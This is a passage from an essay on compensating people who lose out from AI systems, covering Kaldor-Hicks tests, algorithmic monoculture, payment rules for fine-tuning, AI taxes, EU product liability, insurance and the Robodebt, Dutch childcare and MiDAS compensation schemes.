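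In 1974 Robin Boadway found that this sum can be positive when society has gained nothing. Suppose that goods move from Eve to Adam, the total amount of each good stays the same, and prices change. Let x and y be a person's goods before and after, let p be the new prices, and let e be the least she could spend at those prices to be as well off as she was before. Her compensating variation is

CV = p·y − e

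She could always be as well off as before by buying her old goods, so e can't be more than p·x. It will be less if she can save money by switching to goods that have become cheaper. Adding up over everybody gives

sum of CV ≥ p·(total y) − p·(total x) = 0

The right-hand side is zero because the totals are the same. If anyone can save by switching, the sum is greater than zero, even though there is no more of anything than before. The same reasoning applies at the old prices if the goods move back to Eve, so the move and its reversal both appear to be improvements. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law concludes that this measure is even less consistent than the Kaldor-Hicks test.

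A developer can probably ignore the problems Scitovsky and Boadway raised unless its system is large enough to shift prices across a whole market. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, by Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, shows that if production possibilities stay fixed, reversals occur only with inferior goods, which people buy less of as they get richer. If production possibilities change, a reversal requires the old and new limits on production to cross. Zerbe and Scott think a change in the law could easily make them cross. But a change in an assistant's tone would barely affect prices in the wider economy, and adding up gains and losses creates no contradiction when relative prices stay the same.

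A more ordinary problem is that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose that the 100 users would each demand £100 to lose the caveats but could afford only £60 to restore them. If the assistant has caveats, removing them would cost those users £10,000 and gain the others £9,000, so the change fails the test. If it has none, restoring them also fails, because it would be worth £6,000 to the 100 users and cost the others £9,000. Whichever group already has the version it prefers keeps it. Zerbe and Scott note that these two measures of value often differ widely, and that the test can't settle such cases.

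### What the losers can object to

Amartya Sen asked why a change counts as an improvement because the winners could more than compensate the losers, if they don't. DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, sets out the resulting dilemma. If the 900 users pay nothing, the other 100 are each £60 worse off, and it doesn't help them that each of the 900 could have afforded £6.67. If the 900 do pay, the change is a Pareto improvement and can be defended without the Kaldor-Hicks test.

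Sen's argument is a good reason not to treat passing the test as permission to leave people unpaid. Before deciding on payment, a developer can still use the test to find out whether compensation is possible at all. If each of the 100 lost £100 instead of £60, their losses would total £10,000, more than the gainers could cover. The developer would then know to drop the change before anyone designed a payment scheme.

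The losers may also object to measuring gains and losses in pounds. Suppose that an update saves a lawyer ten minutes and costs a cleaner three hours. If the lawyer's time is worth £300 an hour and the cleaner's £15, the lawyer gains £50, the cleaner loses £45, and the update passes the test. Glick and Lozada argue that every definition of an efficiency gain that economists use favours wealthy people and firms. Lozada's draft gives a more provocative example, in which a thief values something more than its owner does. If the theft has no effect on other people's incentives, it passes the test when the thief is rich enough to pay for the item and fails when the thief is too poor.

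An operator could count a poor person's losses more heavily, but it would then have to choose the weights, which is the judgement Kaldor and Hicks hoped to avoid. They didn't really avoid it, because counting every pound equally is also a choice of weights. Hicks had criticised earlier economists for ignoring that money matters more to the poor.

DeMartino also reports Mark White's objection, which draws on Immanuel Kant, that harming some people without their consent to benefit others treats them merely as a means. The objection doesn't seem to apply to every unpaid loss. The developer isn't using the 100 people who miss the caveats as a means, because the 900 would gain just as much if those 100 had never used the assistant. The lender is harder to defend, because it saves money by refusing to look into why the carers stopped working. Paying the carers wouldn't fully answer the objection,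 because nobody asked whether they would accept the money.

### Gains over many changes

Defenders of leaving losers unpaid argue that one change may leave a person worse off, but if society adopts every change whose gains exceed its losses, she should benefit from most of the others and end up ahead. Hicks (1941) and Richard Posner (1980) made related arguments. Polinsky worked out a version for many changes at once in *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria* (1972). In the passage DeMartino quotes, Polinsky argues that if the effects of the changes fall more or less at random, each person can expect to gain from the changes as a whole, and the chance of ending up worse off can be close to zero.

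If this works, it answers most of the objections. Later gains compensate the losers. Somebody who expected to come out ahead could reasonably agree to the arrangement in advance, so nobody would be using her for the benefit of others. The developer also wouldn't have to spend £3,000 on finding and paying 100 people.

The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino also quotes, asks whether you would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that causes anyone a loss and stays at an income of $3 a day, or one that allows innovation and reaches $137 a day. Few people would choose the first, which is a strong argument against letting every loser block a change. But a society could also allow innovation and pay the people it hurts most. McCloskey seems to leave room for this by adding "perhaps with a social safety net like Norway's", since a safety net actually compensates people.

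According to DeMartino, the argument holds only if losses are small compared with the gains a person receives over time, and Polinsky assumes that they never bankrupt anyone. Losing from one change must not make a person more likely to lose from the next. Losses must also fall more or less at random across the population and be of a kind that money or other goods can offset.

The assistant can be used to see how much depends on this. Suppose that the developer makes a series of changes like the one above, and that each user has a 10% chance of losing from each of them, whatever happened before. On average, a user gains

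0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £60 = £3

per change. After n changes, a user who has lost k times is ahead by 10(n − k) − 60k = 10n − 70k pounds. She is therefore behind if she has lost more than one time in seven. The table compares this with a case in which the same 100 users lose every time.

| Changes so far | Users behind if losses are random | Users behind if the same 100 always lose | Total loss of each of those 100 |
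|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | £60 |
| 20 | 32% | 10% | £1,200 |
| 100 | 7% | 10% | £6,000 |
| 200 | 3% | 10% | £12,000 |

Even when the conditions hold, the reassurance can take a long time to come true. After 20 changes, almost a third of users are behind, though most by no more than £80. If the same people always lose, they fall further behind with each change. Yet each of the 200 changes passes the Kaldor-Hicks test by the same £3,000.

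Zerbe and Scott ran a larger simulation of public projects. Each project's benefits exceeded its costs and went to people chosen at random, while everybody paid towards the costs according to US income tax brackets. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people had gained overall, and adding more projects hardly changed that. The remaining 10% were mostly the highest earners, who paid about 70% of the costs but were no more likely to benefit. When everyone paid the same, the proportion who gained overall quickly rose to 100% in most simulations. Even when forecasts were so poor that only 60% of projects turned out to be worth their cost, 78% of people still gained overall on average.

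The result was more sensitive to who won. In another version, benefiting from one project made a person more likely to benefit from the next. When the adjustment to people's chances was below 10% per project, 91% of simulations left at least nine in ten people ahead. For adjustments below 30%, only 60% did. With stronger links, the results varied so much that Zerbe and Scott no longer think it safe to assume that nearly everyone gains. Their model also understates how much people can lose, because it leaves out losses such as a home or a career and assumes that at worst a person pays a share of a project's cost and gets nothing back.

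DeMartino doubts that economic policy has met these conditions. US workers who lost jobs to freer trade generally didn't find others that paid as well. Investors and high earners gained from freer trade, and then from financial deregulation and tax reform. He treats the resulting rise in inequality as preliminary evidence that the same groups kept winning and losing, though inequality has other possible causes.

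### Whether AI systems spread their losses

Like Hansson's test, the long-run defence works better if a person who loses with one operator can succeed with another. Suppose 20 employers each turn down 75% of applicants, and their decisions are independent. An applicant's chance of being turned down by all 20 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same model in the same way, the chance is 75%.

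Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the formal version to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, and notes that Bommasani and others later extended it to foundation models. These are large general models on which companies build many products, and a bias in one can carry over into all the products built on it.

Using different models may help less than one might hope, because employers who buy from competing suppliers could still shut out some of the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses earlier work on the idea that models that share components are more likely to produce correlated outputs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a 2025 hiring study in which a variety of language models still produced high rates of total exclusion, where every model rejects the same applicant.

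*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also provides evidence from real applicants, using data from pymetrics, whose models screen applicants for employers. People who made between 2 and 13 applications were considerably more likely to get the same result every time than the study's baseline predicted. That includes people who succeeded every time, and some applicants are better suited to these jobs than others, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models made mistakes. But a person whom every employer turns down, rightly or wrongly, isn't receiving the later gains that the long-run defence relies on to make up for a refusal.

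The losses may also fall more heavily on some groups. *Monocultural Biases* finds that correlated biases in language models give groups unequal chances of being rejected by every employer. It contrasts this with a 2022 study of human hiring, in which employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than White ones, but differed greatly from each other. An applicant who met a prejudiced employer could therefore hope that the next one would be fairer. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models' outputs more alike, which suggests that models may come to share values as well as errors. They don't share all of their values and errors, since some audits have found that language models discriminate against women in hiring and others have found the reverse.

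*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to loans. If several banks rely on one model, trying another bank protects an applicant far less than it would if the banks' errors were independent. This affects the former carers even in the short run. The borrowers' gain of £350,000 exceeded the carers' loss of £200,000 because each carer could borrow elsewhere for an extra £500. If other lenders adopt the same rule, carers may have to pay much more or go without a loan. If the average loss across the 400 carers exceeds £875, the rule fails the Kaldor-Hicks test too. Each lender's rule could still have passed when assessed separately, on the assumption that the other lenders would keep lending to carers.

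This evidence bears only indirectly on the long-run defence. Most of it concerns hiring, and it compares decisions by different employers, whereas the defence depends on who loses from one change after another. A carer who can't get a loan might still gain enough from better medical AI or cheaper legal advice to be better off overall, and this becomes more plausible as the range of changes widens. But no lender can promise her those gains, and her employment gap stays on her record from one application to the next, so her losses from this rule are neither random nor independent.

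An operator that expects later changes to make up for users' losses could check whether the same users keep losing. If each change hurts 100 of the assistant's 1,000 users at random, about ten of those who lose from one change should also lose from the next. If 60 do, the operator has no grounds for telling them that later changes will make up for it. It would have to alter the assistant or find the money to pay them.

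## Ways to pay the losers: transfers, taxes, liability and insurance

An operator that compensates the people its system disadvantages has to decide who provides the money, how to identify the losers and how to measure each person's loss. It also has to consider incentives, because some schemes reward losers for exaggerating and others leave the operator with little reason to change a harmful system.

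### Charging groups for their influence on a model

Payment can start when a developer combines people's values into one model. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share a model and the cost of tuning it. Each group reports its size and how much it values different responses. The developer then trains the model to maximise the total value to the groups, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model.

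Groups have a reason to lie about how much they value a model's responses. Suppose a hospital values detailed answers at 10 and brief ones at 6. If it reports 0 for brief answers, training will push the model further towards detail than its honest ratings would. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group that sees some value in every response but prefers some to others can always gain by misreporting. They show that most other groups probably can too.

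Their solution is to charge each group for the loss that its report causes the others:

payment = (value to the others if the developer ignored this group) − (value to the others of the model it actually trains)

Both values take the penalty into account. Suppose the developer of the assistant with 1,000 users has only two versions to choose from and applies no penalty. The 900 users who like direct answers value the new version at £9,000 in total, and the 100 who rely on caveats value the old one at £6,000. If everyone reports honestly, the developer chooses the new version. Without the 900 users' report, it would have kept the old one, so their report costs the other 100 users £6,000, and the 900 pay that amount in total. The 100 pay nothing because their report doesn't change the result.

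If the 100 claimed that the caveats were worth £10,000 to them, they would get the caveats. But they would pay £9,000, the amount the others lost, for something worth £6,000 to them, and end up £3,000 worse off than if they had been honest. The 900 can't gain by exaggerating either, because their payment depends on the other group's loss.

The 900 pay exactly what the 100 lose, but the money goes to the developer, so it doesn't compensate the 100, who are each still £60 worse off. Sun and colleagues prove that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it, but their proof compares the new model with having no model at all. Such a group may still prefer the old version.

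Passing the money on to the losers would give them a reason to exaggerate their losses. If the developer paid the 100 whatever loss they reported, they could report £8,900. The direct version would still win, the 900 would pay £8,900, and the 100 would receive £2,900 more than they lost. Changing the refund formula doesn't solve the problem, because for the common training methods that Sun and colleagues analyse, any other payment rule that keeps a group honest can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

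The developer could instead give the 100 a fixed £6,000, perhaps based on the market price of similar advice. It would have to pay them even if the caveats stayed, because paying only if the caveats were removed could reward the 100 for hiding their loss. Suppose the direct version were worth only £5,000 to the 900. If everyone reported honestly, the caveats would stay, and the 100 would pay £5,000 for something worth £6,000 to them. They would do better to report no loss, lose the caveats and collect the £6,000.

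Sun and colleagues simulated two pairs of groups with Llama-2 7B, a small open model. In one pair, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group could get a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or distorting its preferences, but once the researchers subtracted the payment, groups did best by reporting honestly in every case. The researchers represented the groups with reward models, so the test doesn't show whether real people would understand or trust the rule.

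Calculating the exact payments also takes an extra training run for each group. And the rule doesn't work with some training methods designed for fairness, including one that aims to help the worst-off group. A developer that chose such a method out of concern for people like the former carers would need another way to keep reports honest.

### Protecting losers without paying them

Developers can get honest reports without charging anyone if they ignore how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways to do this, and people gain nothing by exaggerating under either. In voting by issues, people say only which of two responses they prefer, and the developer combines the votes on each question separately. In random dictatorship, the developer picks a person at random and follows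 that person's preferences.

The disadvantage is that a minority with a lot at stake gets no extra weight against an indifferent majority. If the direct assistant were worth only £1 to each of the 900, a majority vote would still remove the caveats, for a net loss of £5,100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all of the benefit a developer could have achieved. In the data they examined on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because such lopsided conflicts were uncommon.

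Another proposal is to put a floor under each person's welfare. The developer looks for the model with the highest total benefit that leaves nobody below the floor, which amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Standard training would have left some of them worse off than a model that chose between responses at random. Floors limited those losses but reduced the average benefit, and the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

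With a floor, everyone else gets a slightly less helpful model instead of having to send money to the losers. But the developer still has to know who the losers are and how much they would lose. People who report greater harm may get more weight, so a floor presumably brings back the temptation to exaggerate.

### Taxing the gains from AI

A government can raise money through taxes without asking anyone what they have lost. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when a tax could leave no worker worse off as AI improves. Some workers in the model, such as customer service staff, do tasks that AI can take over, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Others help build AI, and their wages grow faster than the economy. A third group, which includes teachers and nurses, does neither, and its wages grow in line with the economy.

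Total output rises, so a tax on the builders can restore the replaceable workers' old wages and still leave the builders better off. The table shows a simple case of the model with equal numbers of replaceable workers and builders, where the two groups are equally important in the rest of the economy. Only builders make AI, and both groups start with a wage of 100.

| AI productivity relative to first adoption | Replaceable workers' wage before transfers | Builders' wage before tax | Tax that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax that gives both groups the same income |
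|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

The tax needed to keep the other workers from losing income rises at first, then falls because the builders' wages grow faster than the amount those workers need. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising. A government therefore has to decide whether it owes the losers their old income or a share of the gains from the progress that caused their loss.

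Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, taxing its profits would not raise enough to cover workers' losses when other companies first adopt AI. In one simulation, a profit tax covered the losses on its own only once AI was about 5.9 times as productive as at first adoption. Until then, the government would also have to tax AI's builders. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would leave more to share, because a monopolist restricts output.

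These results assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax. If engineers worked less or moved abroad to avoid the tax, the government would collect less and might have to leave someone worse off. The model also leaves out the cost of retraining and the difficulty of finding a new job. Retraining helps those who become builders, but it doesn't narrow the wage gap between the two groups while AI is still taking over tasks.

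Real governments would also find it harder to identify the losers. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same, so the same payment can compensate them all. A real translator may earn less because of AI, or because her main client has gone out of business. If the government pays everyone in her occupation the same amount, it will pay some people too much and others too little.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes could also discourage harmful activity and pay for better oversight of AI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use. Electricity use is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it goes to AI.

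A tax like Virginia's makes sense when the harm is a higher electricity bill for the neighbours, but it has almost nothing to do with the values built into a model. The assistant probably uses slightly less electricity when it leaves out the caveats, so its developer would pay less tax while the 100 users lost out. Faivre and Cen accept that privacy loss and discrimination may be poorly suited to taxation. A government could still spend the revenue on people with such complaints, but it would need some other way to find them.

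### When payment increases displacement

Writers and artists whose work trains AI are easier to identify, at least if they sell that work through a platform that keeps records. But *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that paying them can cause them to lose their remaining customers.

In one economic model, a platform sells the work of two creators, one of whom produces higher-quality work, alongside content from an AI system trained on the work of both. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, is a real example. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI content. A creator who can't cover her costs leaves the platform and withdraws her work from the training data.

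If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to keep the weaker creator in business through sales, so it keeps the price of creators' work low. If it has to share its AI revenue with creators who contribute data, the weaker creator's share is enough to make her stay, so the platform can charge more for creators' work and steer buyers towards AI. The table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations.

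| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI content | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Buyers who choose AI | 60% | 92.5% |

The AI system is equally good in both cases, so payment alone causes the difference. Both creators end up with more money. The weaker one, who had only just covered her costs, receives about 15 times as much as before, even though nobody buys her work. Whether she is better off overall depends on how much she cares about having customers, which the model doesn't measure.

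In this example, buyers are the new losers, because the benefit they get beyond what they pay falls by about 95% and nobody compensates them. Total benefit still rises, because AI can match many buyers' tastes better than the creators can. The platform's profit falls by about 9%, so it would pay only if the law required it. If the creators' costs were higher, the platform might pay voluntarily, since keeping them in business through sales would be more expensive.

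The result depends on the platform needing creators' data and losing access to it when they leave. It can also change if buyers must work hard to get what they want from the AI system. If the platform paid creators according to how much their data improved the system, a displaced creator whose data added little might earn too little to stay. Luo and colleagues have not tested the model on a real platform, but they give a clear reason to ask what a payment replaces, which in their model is the platform's need to keep the creator's customers.

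### What product liability covers

Liability makes a company pay only after somebody proves a claim, so claimants and courts do most of the work of finding the losers and measuring their losses. The main new EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective system won't have to prove that its maker was careless, which should encourage makers to prevent defects.

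The Directive covers losses from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, though people can still claim for them under any other laws that apply.

That excludes almost everyone who loses out at the lender. A carer who pays £500 more for a loan elsewhere has suffered a purely financial loss, and so have the 600 applicants the lender refused by mistake. Even a clear error by the model would not give those applicants a claim under the Directive. The same gap affects people who use AI agents to spend money for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the Directive makes companies liable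 for harm to people but not for lost money.

A system can work exactly as its maker intended and still be defective, because the test is whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Suppose one of the 100 users is injured by taking a dangerous dose of medicine because the new assistant left out a warning. She may have a claim, even though the developer removed the warnings on purpose. The developer might reply that the Directive doesn't treat information as a product, and a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the system or only in the information it gave her. The other 99, who each spent £60 on advice elsewhere, have no claim, because the Directive doesn't cover that kind of loss.

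People who do have a claim get some help proving it. According to the law firm Reed Smith's guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts will be able to order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. They will also be able to presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many seem likely to be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. The new rules apply to products that reach the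 market after 8 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company and may have to use the older law.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make it easier to sue when somebody's fault led an AI system to cause harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are now split over bringing such rules back. The original proposal could have helped some people with financial losses or discrimination claims prove their case. It would not have helped the carers much, because they would still have had to show that the lender was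 at fault, and it had only applied a policy the carers thought unfair.

### Insurance against a predictable loss

Liability insurance spreads the cost of claims among operators, but it generally pays only what an operator legally owes. If the carers have no claim against the lender, its insurer has no claim to pay. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies cover the new kinds of liability, such as lost data and psychological injury, and to read the exclusions closely. Companies also buy "errors and omissions" cover, which typically pays for professional mistakes, so it suits a complaint about an error much better than one about a system's values.

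Insurance can also weaken the incentive that liability gives operators to make their systems safer, if they pay the same premium however many people their systems harm. An insurer could charge careless operators more, but it would need to know how often their systems cause harm, and appeal figures don't measure that reliably.

Even if the lender had a duty to compensate the carers, insurance would be an odd way to pay for it. Insurance works best when nobody knows who will suffer a loss. The lender can predict that its rule will cost about 400 carers £500 each, so an insurer would charge at least £200,000, and the lender might as well pay the carers itself.

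Applicants could in principle insure themselves before they knew whether they would become carers. If 4% of them lost £500 each, a fair premium would be £20 plus the insurer's costs. But people with elderly parents or plans for children would be the most eager to buy, and the price would rise until few others wanted the policy. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, but it would be much like a tax on applicants to pay for the lender's rule.

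Some European countries have a more promising arrangement for medicines. According to the Directive's preamble, their schemes compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective. A medicine can be good for most patients and still injure a few, and under these schemes the injured don't have to show that anyone made a mistake. The Directive lets countries keep such schemes, and nothing in it prevents similar ones for AI.

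A scheme like that would suit the carers better than any other form of liability or insurance. The lender could pay into a fund, and each carer could claim the difference between the lender's interest rate and the rate she had to accept elsewhere. The fund would have to distinguish carers from other people with gaps in their employment, which the lender's rule avoids doing. The fund could ask each carer to prove why she had stopped working, but the lender could use the same proof to disregard the gap and give her the loan.

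## Compensation after automated government decisions

A fund for the carers would be tiny compared with the compensation schemes some governments set up after automated decisions went wrong. Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each accused thousands of people of taking public money they weren't entitled to, and later paid compensation. None of them used anything like a modern language model. Most of the harm came from rules that people had chosen, which computers helped to apply on a scale staff could not have managed by hand.

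### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services looked for overpaid benefits using a method called income averaging. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The department instead took a total from tax records, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$20,000 in ten fortnights of work and honestly claim benefits for the other 16, when she earned nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$769 in every fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid in all 16. Unless she could explain the difference, the system would raise a debt and add a 10% penalty.

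Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

Dividing income by 26 is simple arithmetic rather than artificial intelligence, and the department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The scheme changed how the department used the results. According to the Royal Commission that investigated it, quoted at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff had previously treated a discrepancy as a reason to examine a file, and examined about 20,000 a year. Robodebt set out to cover 866,857 possible overpayments, and people had to disprove the tax figure themselves. The department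 asked them about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. Only about 40% of people made contact in the pilots, so the system could be expected to average most people's income. By late January 2017 it had done this to 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online process.

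Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair* reports that the national anti-corruption commission later found that he was not corrupt, and that he had failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. Both inquiries blamed people, though they divided the blame differently.

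### Appeals that succeeded and changed nothing

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many succeeded. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal's first tier questioned averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted the method. But first-tier decisions were not published, and each settled only one person's debt.

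In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging his decision, yet the department neither changed its method nor told the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. It also never appealed a loss to the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 it received internal advice against one such appeal because the appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Like Arkansas when it made exceptions for individual claimants, the department could lose single cases and still keep the rule.

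Outside oversight did not work either. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, officials first supplied newer legal advice that supported averaging. They handed over the 2014 warning only when pressed, with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied.

The law that created a replacement tribunal addresses much of this. Kyrou explains that the new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions and report systemic problems to ministers, and that it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. He would like to think that a tribunal with these powers would have acted by March 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that staff generally stop collecting a debt while somebody disputes it, which would limit the harm even if the appeal took years.

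### Three rounds of payment

The Australian government first refunded the money it had collected, mostly in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. In September 2022 it distributed a further A$112 million to settle a class action. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) shows that people received more if they had repaid more and gone without their money for longer, so the payment worked like interest. The settlement would average about A$300 each across all 381,000 people who had paid.

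The third round happened because the Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the earlier settlement.

Claimants can now choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Most people who paid money towards an averaged debt can receive a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Under an individual assessment, claimants can receive up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that followed from a financial or physical loss, up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric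 illness, and further sums for other losses.

About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The company that funded the case will take a A$35 million commission, leaving about A$440 million, or roughly A$3,500 per registered person. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the funder had asked for A$71.25 million and has appealed. A larger commission would leave less for people who choose individual assessment, because the fixed payments do not shrink.

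In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said that fixed payments would be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and that individual payments were expected to start in mid-2028. The court had heard that all individual payments would be finished by the end of July 2028, which now looks optimistic.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From the mid-2000s until 2019 it applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay all €10,000. From 2013 a risk model helped select applications for checking, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The all-or-nothing rule and officials' readiness to suspect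 fraud then determined what happened to the parents they investigated.

The Dutch parents' appeals failed for a different reason from those in Australia. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, agreed with the tax authority's strict reading of the law. Until then, the parents were in effect complaining about values, since officials were applying a harsh rule much as the courts thought they should. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice and criticised the courts and parliament as well as the government, which resigned the following month.

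The state then promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 and began paying in 2021. About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service. Officials had assessed almost all of these parents by the end of 2025. Eerste Kamer (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch Senate, reports that 60% of recognised victims received exactly €30,000 and that the average was about €40,400, so the other 40% averaged about €56,000. Total payments of just over €1.7 billion imply about 42,000 recognised victims.

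Families could also get help with their debts and support from several smaller schemes. In another document from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government told parliament that it had cancelled 98% of the public debts of parents whose debt problems arose during the scandal. A family that used every scheme received about €117,500 on average, not counting compensation for additional damage.

Claims for additional damage were still unfinished in 2026. The government had changed the procedures several times to help parents, and some victims delayed applying because they expected a better route, as a ministerial letter that 1848 published acknowledges. Another 286 parents applied in the two months after the deadline of 31 March 2026 (Officiële Bekendmakingen), and officials must decide whether to accept each late claim.

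### Michigan's MiDAS

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a US$52 million system called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. The system automatically accused tens of thousands of people, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had automatically imposed large penalties. Claimants in a separate federal lawsuit alleged that MiDAS sent questionnaires about discrepancies to online accounts that many people had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. People who missed the questionnaire could easily miss the chance to appeal too, and learn of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

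The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). It reversed many of its findings and refunded money, but claimants who wanted damages had to sue. They filed a class action in 2015. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court enforced a short deadline for giving notice of a claim, which excluded many claimants. The state agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payments due by the end of March.

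*Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the claimants' lawyers, Pitt Law, says that more than 3,000 people share the settlement, an average of at most about US$6,700 each before any deductions. The judge congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people they were able to represent, who were about 8% of the agency's first estimate.

FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* describes a later, separate case about people whose money the agency took between March 2020 and April 2024 without following the proper process.

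### How the schemes compare

| Measure | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of victims reached | About a third registered for the latest settlement; refunds came earlier | About 42,000 recognised among 69,500 applicants; people who never applied are not counted | About 8% shared the settlement; refunds were separate |
| Time from the end of the practice to payment | About 1 year for refunds, 7 for fixed payments, nearly 9 for individual ones | About 2 years for the first €30,000 payments, 6 for full assessments | Over 8 years |
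| Cost of paying | Up to A$108.5 million for administration, lawyers and the funder | At least 69,000 assessments to find about 42,000 victims | 15 months of work on payment details and lawyers' fees after the settlement |
| Losses left unpaid | Losses above the caps, and those of people who did not register | Additional damage that parents have not claimed or officials have not yet assessed | Damages for people outside the court's deadline |

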